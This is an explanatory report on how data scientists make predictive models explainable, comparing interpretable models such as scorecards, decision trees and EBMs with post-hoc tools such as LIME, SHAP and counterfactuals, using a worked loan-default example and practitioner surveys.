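# How Data Scientists Make Models Explainable in Practice

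## Two ways to make a model explainable, and who asks for it

Explainability is whether people can understand why a predictive model gives the answers it does. A predictive model is a program that learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. A bank might use one to estimate the chance of default from a loan application, and a hospital might use one to estimate the chance of death from a patient's record. Some models are short enough to print on a card. Others combine thousands of small calculations that no person can follow, so the organisations that run them depend on separate software to explain them. Data scientists choose between these two approaches and do most of the work on either.

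### From data to deployment

A data scientist builds, tests or maintains predictive models as a job, sometimes with the title of machine-learning engineer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Data Scientists*, counted about 245,900 jobs in the occupation in 2024 and projects that the number will grow 34% by 2034. Insurance carriers and related firms account for a tenth of those jobs.

The work starts with finding and cleaning data. Much of the data is tabular, with one row per loan applicant, for example, and one column, or feature, for each thing the lender knows about that person. The data scientist fits a model to some of the rows and tests it on others. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, describes what comes next. The team compares the new model's score with that of the model already running. If the new one does better, they review the change, perhaps release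 it to a growing share of users, and keep records in case they have to undo it. Then they watch the live results, look for groups of cases where the predictions go wrong, and patch known failures with hand-written rules. A team could do nearly all of this without learning why the model makes the predictions it does.

### Who wants reasons, and what for

A good test score can hide a bad model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the held-out messages right. One of its predictions relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so relying on it raised the test score, but it would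 probably have failed on messages from other sources.

In a better-known medical case, a model of pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die, although doctors regard asthma as a risk factor. *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, explains that hospitals treated asthma patients earlier and more aggressively, and the model had no features describing that treatment. The researchers noticed only because they had used a model they could read. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have given its asthma patients lower priority.

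Molnar's chapter lists improving the model, discovery and justification as the three goals of interpretability. Finding errors is a large part of improving the model. In discovery, the pattern matters more than the prediction. For example, a phone company that knows which customers are about to leave still needs to know why before it can respond sensibly, because vouchers will not help if the customers are leaving over too many emails. The demand for justification comes from people other than the data scientist.

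Many of the people who ask for explanations are colleagues. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and sorted the people around a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders are the data scientists and engineers. Breakers, such as doctors, business analysts, product managers and auditors, know the subject or the rules well enough to say when a model isn't working as it should. Consumers act on the output and often work for the same company as the builders. One person can have more than one of these roles.

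The requests start early. Interviewees in finance described meeting with business analysts, before any model existed, to agree on which features made sense for judging credit. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors together wrote a "model white paper" that explained what each feature meant and why using it would not break the law. The need to persuade people inside the firm can also determine which kind of model is used. In the *Introduction* to his textbook, Molnar reports that many data scientists and statisticians have told him they use simpler models partly because they could not convince their boss to accept a black box. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from people describing their own choices.

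People affected by a model's decisions also need explanations. A rejected loan applicant can contest the decision only if someone can say what it was based on. The bank's own staff want the reason too. A head of AI at one bank told Hong and colleagues that its representatives look for explanations that would help them turn a declined loan into an accepted one, and an interviewee at another financial firm said that sales staff are often more curious about a refusal than the customer is.

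Regulators are the last large group, though their demands often reach the data scientist through an internal department. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on about twenty interviews with data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanation tools. At the financial firms, every deployed model had to pass an internal audit by risk and legal teams. The auditors wanted to know, among other things, whether a small change to an applicant's data would change the output drastically. Other interviewees wanted help after deployment. One organisation could measure how far each feature had drifted from its values in the training data, but could not tell which drifting features mattered much to the model.

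The ranking of these goals is less certain. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project where they had used an explanation method, and let them select several goals.

| Goal of the explanation | Share of 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in the data | 58.8% |
| Enhancing trust | 58.8% |
| Debugging the model | 52.9% |
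| Complying with regulations | 8.8% |

The last figure amounts to three people. The sample mixed academic researchers with people in industry, so the figure probably understates how much regulation affects a data scientist at a bank. Still, it is consistent with a second set of interviews, in which Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations about how explanations were used. The most common audience was the engineers who had built the model, and they used explanations to check their own work.

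"Enhancing trust" is an ambiguous goal. The newsgroup explanation was useful because it destroyed trust in a classifier that didn't deserve any. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, state the general principle that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may decide not to. An organisation that wants explanations in order to win users over has a different goal, which a misleading explanation might serve just as well.

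Rudin and colleagues also grant that many models need no explaining. Their examples are advertising, where little is at stake, and software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, where a person can check and correct the result.

### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

An inherently interpretable model is one that a person can read directly. The clearest example is a scorecard. Suppose a lender gives an applicant ten points for five years in the same job, subtracts fifteen for each missed payment, applies four more rules of this kind, and lends to anyone who scores above sixty. The applicant, the loan officer and the auditor can all do this calculation, which is the entire model. Short decision trees and small regression models are also inherently interpretable.

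Such a model is readable because its form is restricted, and the restriction depends on the field. Rudin (2018) lists several kinds in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A data scientist may cap the number of features, or require that the predicted risk never falls as the number of missed payments rises. However, Hong and colleagues point out that a decision tree with very many nodes, or a linear model with very many variables, is still very hard to understand, even though it is transparent in principle.

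A black-box model is the opposite case. Rudin uses the term for a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or one that its owner keeps secret. Even a six-line scorecard is a black box to everyone outside the company that sells it if the company keeps it secret.

For a black box, a data scientist can use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate their tool, LIME, with a model that predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists the symptoms that counted most in the prediction, with sneezing and headache in favour and the absence of fatigue against. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows and decide whether to accept the prediction. This type of explanation, which gives each feature a number for its contribution, is called a feature attribution. Other post-hoc methods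 find, for example, the smallest change to an application that would have turned a refusal into an approval.

Explaining a model after it is built leaves the model and its predictions unchanged, so data scientists can choose whichever model predicts best. But because the explanation is separate from the model, it may not match what the model does.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance by ranking the features that matter most across all patients. A local explanation covers one prediction. The flu list is local, so it doesn't show how the model treats patients in general. A feature at the top of the global ranking may play no part in a given case, and the reverse also happens. A scorecard provides both kinds of explanation, since the card itself is global and the arithmetic for one applicant is local.

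Most disputes in this field involve two measures, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how well the model's predictions match what happens. Data scientists estimate it on held-out data using several scores, and often use "accuracy" loosely for all of them. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. In the pneumonia case, an explanation reporting that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death would have been terrible medical advice, but it would have had high fidelity because the model did work that way.

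### Two words with no agreed boundary

Rudin uses "interpretability" for readable models and "explainability" for accounts produced afterwards, and Moshkovitz and colleagues draw a similar distinction. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, while interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. The doctor's list of flu symptoms is a clear example of explainability under Rudin's definition, but the NIST framework treats a description of why a system made a particular prediction as a remedy for poor *interpretability*.

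Other sources do not separate the two terms. *Interpretability*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Molnar's book, treats them as interchangeable. ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term for whatever enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study with participants from industry and academia, 7 of 15 were willing to use the terms interchangeably. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) still finds the terms inconsistent across the literature.

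From here on, this report uses "explainable" for both routes, as the ISO/IEC document does. It uses "inherently interpretable" only for models that people can read directly, and "post-hoc explanation" only for explanations that a separate method produces.

### How the two routes came to compete

For most of the history of statistics, there was only one way to make a model explainable. Legendre and Gauss used linear regression in the early nineteenth century, and the statisticians who built on it generally wanted to learn about the world. Someone studying alcohol and heart disease, for example, needs to estimate the effect of alcohol, and a regression gives that estimate as a coefficient. Scorecards are simpler still, and Rudin and colleagues note that they are popular in medicine and criminal justice because they are small enough to memorise.

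Machine learning put prediction first, and its models grew larger. Random forests, introduced in 2001, pool the votes of many decision trees. They already came with a built-in ranking of features, so their inventor evidently expected users to ask how the models worked. But Molnar dates the boom in explanation research to around 2015, and much of the attention went to methods that work on any model.

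LIME, in 2016, was one of these. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that inherently interpretable models existed, but argued that an explainer should work with any model, partly because many of the best classifiers were not interpretable and partly because nobody knew what future ones would look like. SHAP followed in 2017, when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* showed that six existing methods, including LIME, shared one underlying form. In it, Lundberg and Lee proposed a way to compute the attributions based on game theory, which they released as code. They agreed that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", but assumed that on large modern datasets the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. They saw explanation tools as a way to relieve the resulting tension between accuracy and interpretability.

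Rudin attacked that premise. Her paper, usually cited by its 2019 journal version, called on data scientists to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to build interpretable models instead. She argued that complex models often have no significant advantage on structured data with meaningful features, and that a post-hoc explanation cannot match its model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the model. She accepted that some application might require a black box, but said she had not yet found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

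The argument has since shifted, but it continues. In their 2026 paper, Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for some models, including large language models. The many data scientists who work with loan applications and patient records can still use either approach.

Evidence can therefore inform the dispute. Data scientists who share Rudin's view should be building scorecards and short trees, while those who share Lundberg and Lee's should be fitting whatever predicts best and running SHAP on it afterwards. It matters which of these they do, and how much accuracy they give up for a model they can read or how much fidelity they give up when explaining one they cannot. Organisations justify the effort by pointing to refused applicants, doctors and auditors, but Bhatt and colleagues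 found that the usual reader of an explanation was the engineer who built the model. This leaves open whether practice serves its stated goals.

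## How interpretable models and explanation tools produce their output

Both routes end in a few numbers or a chart. To see where these come from, it helps to have an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender knows two things about each applicant: whether they have a low income, and whether they have missed a payment before. Its past loans fall equally into the four possible cases, and these shares ended in default:

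| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income not low | 5% | 25% |
| Low income | 15% | 55% |

The average risk is 25%. Low income adds 10 percentage points for someone who has never missed a payment, but 30 points for someone who has. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The case to explain is an applicant with a low income and a missed payment, whose risk is 55%.

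### Logistic regression and scorecards

Logistic regression is the usual first model for a yes/no outcome such as default. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply to the applicant, and converts the total into a probability. The total is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a 25% risk means odds of one to three. The fitting software searches for the weights that make the observed defaults and repayments most probable.

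In the loan data, a starting value of −2.94, a weight of 1.21 for low income and a weight of 1.85 for a missed payment reproduce the risks of 5% for applicants with neither problem, 15% for those with only low income and 25% for those with only a missed payment. For applicants with both problems, the same weights give 52.8%, which is within about two percentage points of the correct risk, even though the model has no interaction term. A real fit would spread this small error over all four cases. The two effects are nearly additive in log-odds but far from additive in percentage points, so whether a model contains an interaction depends partly on the scale.

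However, the weights are hard to put into words. A weight of 1.21 multiplies the odds by about 3.4 for every applicant, but it raises the risk by 10 percentage points for someone with a clean record and almost 28 for someone with a missed payment. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, by Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues at the bank JP Morgan, calls the interpretation of these weights "unwieldy". *Interpretable Models*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, classes logistic regression as monotone but not linear, because a feature always pushes the risk in the same direction but by varying amounts.

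A scorecard avoids some of this by rounding the weights to whole points. The weights 1.21 and 1.85 are roughly in the ratio of two to three, so the lender could give two points for low income and three for a missed payment, then print a table that converts totals of 0, 2, 3 and 5 into risks. The data scientist has to choose the features, how many points each one is worth, and the cut-offs that turn a number such as income into a yes/no question. The software guide *EBM feature binarizer* describes one way to find cut-offs, which is to fit a more flexible additive model first and use the intervals where its curve is flat.

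The finished card's points for low income compare past applicants who had low incomes with those who did not. The card doesn't measure causes, so these points don't show how a pay rise would change one person's risk. Low income may stand in for insecure work or something else the lender never recorded.

### Short decision trees

A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes/no tests. The usual fitting method tries every possible first test and keeps the one that best separates defaulters from repayers. In the loan data, splitting on missed payments gives groups with default risks of 10% and 40%, while splitting on income gives 15% and 35%, so the tree tests missed payments first. The method then repeats the search inside each group. Here it splits both groups on income, which gives four end points, or leaves, with the same four risks as the table.

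The tree captures the interaction without a special term, because income has a separate split on each side. The explanation for the applicant is the path: missed payment, low income, 55%.

The main choice is how large the tree may grow. With a limit of three leaves, the method would keep the income split among people with missed payments, where it separates risks of 25% and 55%, and drop the income split among people with a clean record. Everyone with a clean record would then get a predicted risk of 10%. A reader could easily conclude that low income doesn't matter for these people, when in the data it triples their risk. A larger tree avoids that mistake but takes longer to read.

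Being at the top of the tree also doesn't make a feature the "root cause" of a prediction, because a tree that tested income first and missed payments second would make the same four predictions. With more features, choosing the best split one step at a time can miss a better overall tree. Bau Lab's *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a 2019 algorithm by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer that searches for an optimal small tree, and later work by Xin and colleagues that lets the user pick the most interpretable tree from a set of near-optimal ones.

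### Generalized additive models and the EBM

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each single weight with a curve. With optional terms for pairs of features, its formula is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the risk of default, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fᵢ is a curve that converts one feature into a contribution, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid that does the same for two features together. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. That scale is normally log-odds for yes/no outcomes, but the loan example is easier to follow in percentage points.

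In those units, one additive model of the loan data starts everyone at 5%, then adds 10 points for low income, 20 for a missed payment, and another 20 for having both. The interaction is visible as a separate term. If the data scientist leaves it out, the model's best fit is 0% for applicants with neither factor, 20% for low income alone, 30% for a missed payment alone, and 50% for both, each off by five points.

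The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a GAM that learns its curves by boosting. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released the first implementation in a Python package from Microsoft (*InterpretML*, 2019). The algorithm fits a very small tree to the current errors using only one feature, then adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It does the same with each of the other features in turn and repeats the cycle for up to many thousands of rounds.

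In the loan data, the model might start at the average, 25%. Its errors in the four cases are then −20, −10, 0 and +30 points. Applicants with low income have an average error of +10, so with a learning rate of 0.04, the first step raises their income contribution by 0.4 points and lowers everyone else's by the same amount. The next step does the same for missed payments, where the average error is +15, so the change is 0.6 points. After enough cycles, the contribution of low income settles at +10 and that of a missed payment at +15. The model now predicts 50% for an applicant with both problems, which leaves an error of five points that no curve for a single feature can remove.

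The algorithm then looks for pairs of features that would reduce the remaining error. It fits these pairs by the same kind of repeated correction, as described in *Explainable Boosting Machines*, a page in the guide to PiML, another Python toolkit. For this applicant, the pair term is +5, so the model's sum becomes 25 + 10 + 15 + 5.

This version makes the same four predictions as 5 + 10 + 20 + 20, but it measures effects from the average applicant rather than from an applicant with neither problem. As a result, the interaction is 5 points here instead of 20. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) points out that a function with interactions has no unique breakdown of this kind, so someone has to choose a convention. Even a model that people can read directly therefore needs a note stating the baseline for its numbers.

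The small steps matter when features overlap. If the algorithm fitted income completely before it looked at missed payments, it would credit income with whatever the two have in common. According to Nori and colleagues, the very low learning rate means that the order of the features doesn't matter. The current software no longer works purely in cycles. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page states that the default since February 2024 has mixed in "greedy" steps, which go to the features that offer the largest gain, and that this can change the curves as well as improve accuracy. Setting the parameter greedy_ratio to zero approximately restores the old behaviour. In a GitHub discussion, a maintainer notes that some of these settings bring the algorithm much closer to XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, while keeping the model additive.

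The most important setting for someone reading the model is the number of pair terms. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page gives a default of three times the number of features for yes/no outcomes. A lender with 20 features would get 60 grids in addition to its 20 curves, and an auditor probably wouldn't read them all. The page advises choosing the number with interpretability in mind, perhaps by starting with too many pairs and dropping the least important.

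A data scientist can also edit the finished model. If the curve for missed payments dips for no good reason, the package can force it to rise steadily. InterpretML recommends doing this after training, because during training the algorithm may compensate through a correlated feature and hide the problem. The correction applies only to that curve, so a pair term that includes missed payments can still make the prediction fall as they increase.

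In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) showed data scientists the three forms the output takes: a bar chart ranking the features overall, a plot of each feature's curve, and a bar chart of each feature's contribution to one prediction. The model predicts by looking up these contributions and adding them, so the last chart shows the actual calculation. A plot can expose a dangerous pattern, like the one for asthma in the pneumonia data, but someone who knows medicine has to recognise it.

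### Permutation importance and partial dependence

The remaining methods are post-hoc. Suppose the lender has trained a gradient-boosting model with hundreds of trees, and it has learned the four risks perfectly. The data scientist cannot read the model, but can give it altered rows and see what it predicts.

Permutation importance measures how much worse the model's score gets when a feature becomes useless. The data scientist shuffles one column, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's value, and scores the model again. One common score is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. For the loan model it is 0.1525. Shuffling income raises it by 0.025, to 0.1775, and shuffling missed payments raises it by 0.050, to 0.2025, so missed payments look twice as important as income.

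That ratio depends on the score. If the lender uses accuracy instead, with the model predicting default whenever the risk is above 50%, the score starts at 77.5%. Shuffling income lowers it by 7.5 points and shuffling missed payments lowers it by 10, so missed payments look only a third more important. The data scientist also has to decide whether to use training or held-out rows, and how many times to repeat the shuffle, since each shuffle is random.

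The output is a ranking without plus or minus signs, so it doesn't show whether low income raises or lowers the risk. The method also counts interactions more than once. Shuffling both columns raises the squared error by 0.070, less than the 0.075 total from shuffling each separately, because each separate increase includes the damage to the interaction. A feature can also score well because the model relies on it, even if it matters little in the world, as "Posting" probably would have in the newsgroup classifier.

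Partial dependence shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. For income, the data scientist sets every applicant's income to low and averages the predictions. Half of the applicants have a missed payment, so the average is (15 + 55) / 2 = 35%. Setting every applicant's income to not low gives (5 + 25) / 2 = 15%. The same steps give 10% with no missed payments and 40% with a missed payment. For a feature with many values, the data scientist averages the predictions at a series of values and joins the averages into a curve.

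The partial dependence curve for income rises by 20 points, which is the average of a 10-point effect for half of the applicants and a 30-point effect for the other half. Plotting a separate line for each applicant would show this split but make the chart busier. Partial dependence is also easy to misread as causal, because it sounds like an experiment in which everyone's income changed. The method only changes the income values in the data given to the model, and when features are correlated, some of the altered rows may contain combinations of values that no real person has.

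### LIME: sample, weight, fit

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Sample. Make many altered copies of the applicant by switching features off at random, and record the black box's prediction for each copy.
2. Weight. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Close copies count most.
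3. Fit. Find the linear model, with at most K features, that best matches the predictions under those weights. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The loan applicant has only four possible versions. With a very wide neighbourhood, all four count equally, and the fitted coefficients are 20 points for low income and 30 for a missed payment. With a very narrow neighbourhood, the version with neither problem has almost no influence on the fit, and the coefficients approach 30 and 40. If each change to the applicant halves a version's weight, the coefficients are about 23 and 33.

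All of these are correct answers to slightly different questions about the same model. The wide fit describes the average effect across the table, but predicts 50% for the applicant when the model predicts 55%. The narrow fit matches the applicant and the two nearest cases exactly, but implies a risk of −15% for someone with neither problem. So the width matters a great deal, and it isn't obvious how to set it.

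The impossible −15% comes from fitting a straight line to a probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers fitting the log-odds instead, which can take any value. The coefficients then describe changes in log-odds, which are further from the decision people care about.

With more features, there are too many altered copies to try them all, so the tool tries a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling is a source of uncertainty. Using more samples reduces the uncertainty but takes longer. In their own tests, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. They warn that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the model on the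 samples and showing the result to the user. In the loan example, this would reveal the five-point errors of the wide fit.

The output is a short bar chart, which omits features beyond the limit K even if the model uses them. The chart reveals little about causes, as Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) show in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They trained four types of classifier on data from 1,500 people to recognise who had had a heart attack, then used LIME to explain each model's prediction for the same person. Alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two models and against it in two. LIME may have described all four models correctly, but alcohol can't have had both effects on this person's heart.

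### SHAP: dividing the prediction between the features

SHAP is based on the game theory problem of dividing a payment fairly among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the payment is the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. For the loan, this difference is 55 − 25 = 30 points.

To divide it, SHAP needs an estimate of what the model would predict from only some of the features. It holds the known features at the applicant's values, fills in the others from a set of background rows, and averages the predictions. If the background is the lender's past loans, the average predictions are 25% with nothing known, 35% with only low income known, 40% with only the missed payment known, and 55% with both. The 35% and 40% are the partial dependence values from before.

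SHAP adds the features one at a time, in both possible orders. If low income comes first, it moves the prediction from 25% to 35%, and the missed payment then moves it from 35% to 55%, so low income gets 10 points and the missed payment gets 20. If the missed payment comes first, it moves the prediction from 25% to 40%, and low income then moves it from 40% to 55%, so each gets 15. SHAP then averages the two orders, which gives low income (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.5 points and the missed payment (20 + 15) / 2 = 17.5.

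The general formula for feature i, with d features in all, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that average when feature i is also known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

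The Shapley formula is appealing because it is the only one for additive explanations that meets three requirements from Lundberg and Lee. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. However, the proof takes v as given, and v depends on the background rows.

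#### What the background data changes

For the same applicant and the same model, three backgrounds give three explanations:

| Background applicants | Starting risk | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cases equally | 25% | 12.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Neither problem | 5% | 20 points | 30 points |
| Low income only | 15% | 0 points | 40 points |

In the last row everyone in the background has a low income too, so income cannot explain why this applicant differs from them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar two-feature case and conclude that every attribution is relative to some reference, which people who publish an attribution should state. That seems right, and it matters to refused applicants. The first reason listed in their letter could depend on whether they were compared with all past borrowers or with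 approved ones.

The documentation of the SHAP package recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. If the data scientist supplies none for a tree model, the package uses the training counts stored in the trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that the result then depends on how the trees are built as well as on what the model predicts, whereas with background rows it depends only on the predictions. The difference can be large when features are correlated. For example, *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make identical predictions but assign SHAP values of opposite sign to the same feature.

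Users can also overlook the scale setting. For XGBoost models, the package explains log-odds by default. The loan applicant's values are then about 0.64 and 0.96, measured from a starting point that corresponds to a risk of 20% rather than 25%. To get percentage points, the data scientist has to ask for probabilities and provide background rows.

#### Where the interaction went

The additive model 25 + 10 + 15 + 5 has a separate term for the interaction, the final 5. SHAP has no such term, so it adds half of the 5 points to each feature, raising 10 to 12.5 and 15 to 17.5. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP always divides an interaction equally among the features involved.

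Nobody can reverse the division from the SHAP values alone. Suppose a second model gives risks of 15% for neither problem, 10% for low income only, 20% for a missed payment only, and 55% for both. Its average is also 25%, and its SHAP values for the applicant with both are again 12.5 and 17.5. But in this model, low income on its own reduces the risk by five points, and the extra risk from having both problems is 40 points instead of 20. A loan officer who saw only the two bars could not tell the models apart.

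Looking at more applicants partly reveals the interaction. In the first model, low income gets 12.5 points for applicants with a missed payment and 7.5 for those without, so the dots for low-income applicants would spread vertically on a plot of SHAP values against income. For tree models, the package can also calculate interaction values, a grid with one row and one column per feature. The loan applicant's grid has 10 and 15 on the diagonal and 2.5 in each of the other two cells. The grid shows the interaction directly, but a model with 30 features has 435 pairs to look through.

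This problem does not arise in models without interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg show that SHAP with background rows recovers such a GAM's own curves, even when the features are correlated. SHAP is therefore most faithful on models that people can already read without it.

#### Why tree models are fast to explain

The formula requires a prediction for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature, reaching about a million at twenty features. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than twenty features.

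Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, evaluates only a sample of feature subsets and fits a linear model to the results. It is LIME with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula. The weights force the fit to be exact when no features are known and when all are. In the loan example, the single-feature averages give 10 points for income and 15 for the missed payment. The total must be 30, so the fit splits the remaining five points equally, which gives 12.5 and 17.5 as before.

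Trees allow a shortcut that needs no sampling. An applicant reaches the 55% leaf by having a missed payment and a low income. Adding a hundred features that this path never tests would not change the leaf. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes each path as an AND function of the few features on it, which makes its Shapley values easy to write down. The algorithm calculates these values for every leaf and adds them up.

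*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced the original version, which moves all the subsets down the tree together and tracks the proportion that reaches each leaf. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, that is about 1.2 million steps, however many features the data has. Researchers are still making this faster. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) presents a method whose running time for each leaf depends on the number of different features tested on the path to it.

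#### What a SHAP value leaves out

For one applicant, the package draws a bar or arrow for each feature, which together lead from the average prediction to the applicant's. For the whole model, it usually ranks features by the average size of their contributions.

Low income has a SHAP value of 12.5 points, but if the applicant's income were higher, the prediction would fall by 30 points, from 55% to 25%. Bordt and von Luxburg note that, contrary to popular belief, SHAP does not examine small changes around the applicant, even though it is called a "local" explanation.

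An attribution is further still from a causal effect. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions that users rarely state and that the data satisfy even less often. In Salih and colleagues' heart-attack models, for example, SHAP ranked body mass index third in a gradient-boosting model and last in both a decision tree and a logistic regression, although the models were about equally accurate. SHAP measured how much each model relied on body mass index, and a model can rely instead on other features that carry the same information.

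### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual method looks for the smallest change to an applicant's data that would reverse the lender's decision. It seeks an altered applicant x′ that minimises the distance to the real applicant x, while the model's prediction for x′ falls on the other side of the lender's cut-off. For a complex model, software searches through many candidates. The mlr3 book's *Model Interpretation* chapter covers an R package devoted to this task.

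The changes that would get an applicant approved depend on the lender's cut-off. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 30%. For the applicant with both a missed payment and a low income, removing the missed payment would lower the risk to 15%, and a higher income would lower it to 25%, so either change is enough. At a cut-off of 20%, removing the missed payment is still enough, but a higher income alone is not. At 10%, both problems have to go. SHAP's values are the same at all three cut-offs because they explain the risk, which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

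The data scientist also has to define distance by deciding how many dollars of income are equivalent to one missed payment, and there is no neutral answer. They must choose which features may change as well. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so a useful tool would hold the number of missed payments fixed. With the cut-off at 20%, the applicant would then have no way to qualify.

The output is normally one or more sentences of the form "with an income above this level, the loan would have been approved". People can act on that more easily than on a bar chart, and it reveals less of the model. It omits features that matter but don't need to change. When several changes would work, the software or the data scientist chooses which ones to show the applicant.

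Readers can also easily mistake a counterfactual for a statement about causes, because it sounds like advice. The lender's model was trained on data about people who already had higher incomes, and that data doesn't show what happens when a person's income rises. An applicant who takes a second job to reach the required income might get the loan, if the lender still uses the same model, and be no more likely to repay it.

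## What surveys and forum questions show about the methods in use

A lender with a table of past loans could use any of the methods above. The evidence on which ones organisations choose comes from surveys and online forums. Researchers have asked individuals about one recent project, and regulators have asked financial firms about all their systems at once. People also post questions online when an explanation tool fails or confuses them. These sources are less direct than a list of deployed models would be, with the type of each model and the method its owners use to explain it.

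### Individual projects

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which supplied the earlier figures on the goals of explanation, had 43 respondents. In the projects they described, 34 had used post-hoc methods and the other nine had used only inherently interpretable models. Nine of the 34 had also used an interpretable model, so 18 people had used one in total. The main text of the paper covers only the 34, because most of the questions were about post-hoc methods and the other nine had no experience of them. That is reasonable, but it makes the difference in use between post-hoc methods and interpretable models look larger than it was. Across all 43 respondents, 24 used feature attribution and 18 used an interpretable model.

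Among the 34, feature attribution was by far the most common approach, at 70.6%. Concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of ideas that people recognise, came next at 29.4%, followed by counterfactuals at 26.5%. The 24 mentions of feature attribution were spread over 16 techniques, so no single technique, including SHAP, can have had more than nine.

These people were not typical data scientists. Two thirds of the 43 worked in academia and only nine in industry. Some of their projects were also very different from work on tables of loan data, since eight of the 34 used explanations based on language models and four used mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal calculations of neural networks. Even with a random sample of 34, the 70.6% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random because people chose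 whether to answer.

Three of the nine industry respondents used only interpretable models, compared with five of the 29 academics. These samples are very small, but they give no evidence that interpretable models are preferred mainly by academics.

Respondents could give several answers to each question, and the two groups differed most on why they chose a method and how they checked it:

| Answer | Used post-hoc methods (34 people) | Used only interpretable models (9 people) |
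|---|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 5 |
| Chose it because it was popular | 16 | 4 |
| Chose it because rigorous research backed it | 10 | 6 |
| Meant the explanations for experts outside machine learning | 17 | 7 |
| Checked correctness with a quantitative metric | 12 | 0 |
| Found that the method helped significantly | 15 | 7 |

The most common reason among the 34 post-hoc users was ease or documentation, at 52.9%, while 29.4% cited rigorous research. Among the nine who built interpretable models, research backing was the most common reason. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in twenty. The nine were also more experienced, as none had fewer than three years in machine learning, compared with about a quarter of the 34. The difference may therefore reflect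 who builds interpretable models as much as the models themselves. Interviews give fuller accounts of how teams choose.

The answers about fidelity are more worrying. Eight of the 34 respondents who used post-hoc methods (23.5%) did not check whether their explanations were correct. Five of the eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, and the other three were not sure.

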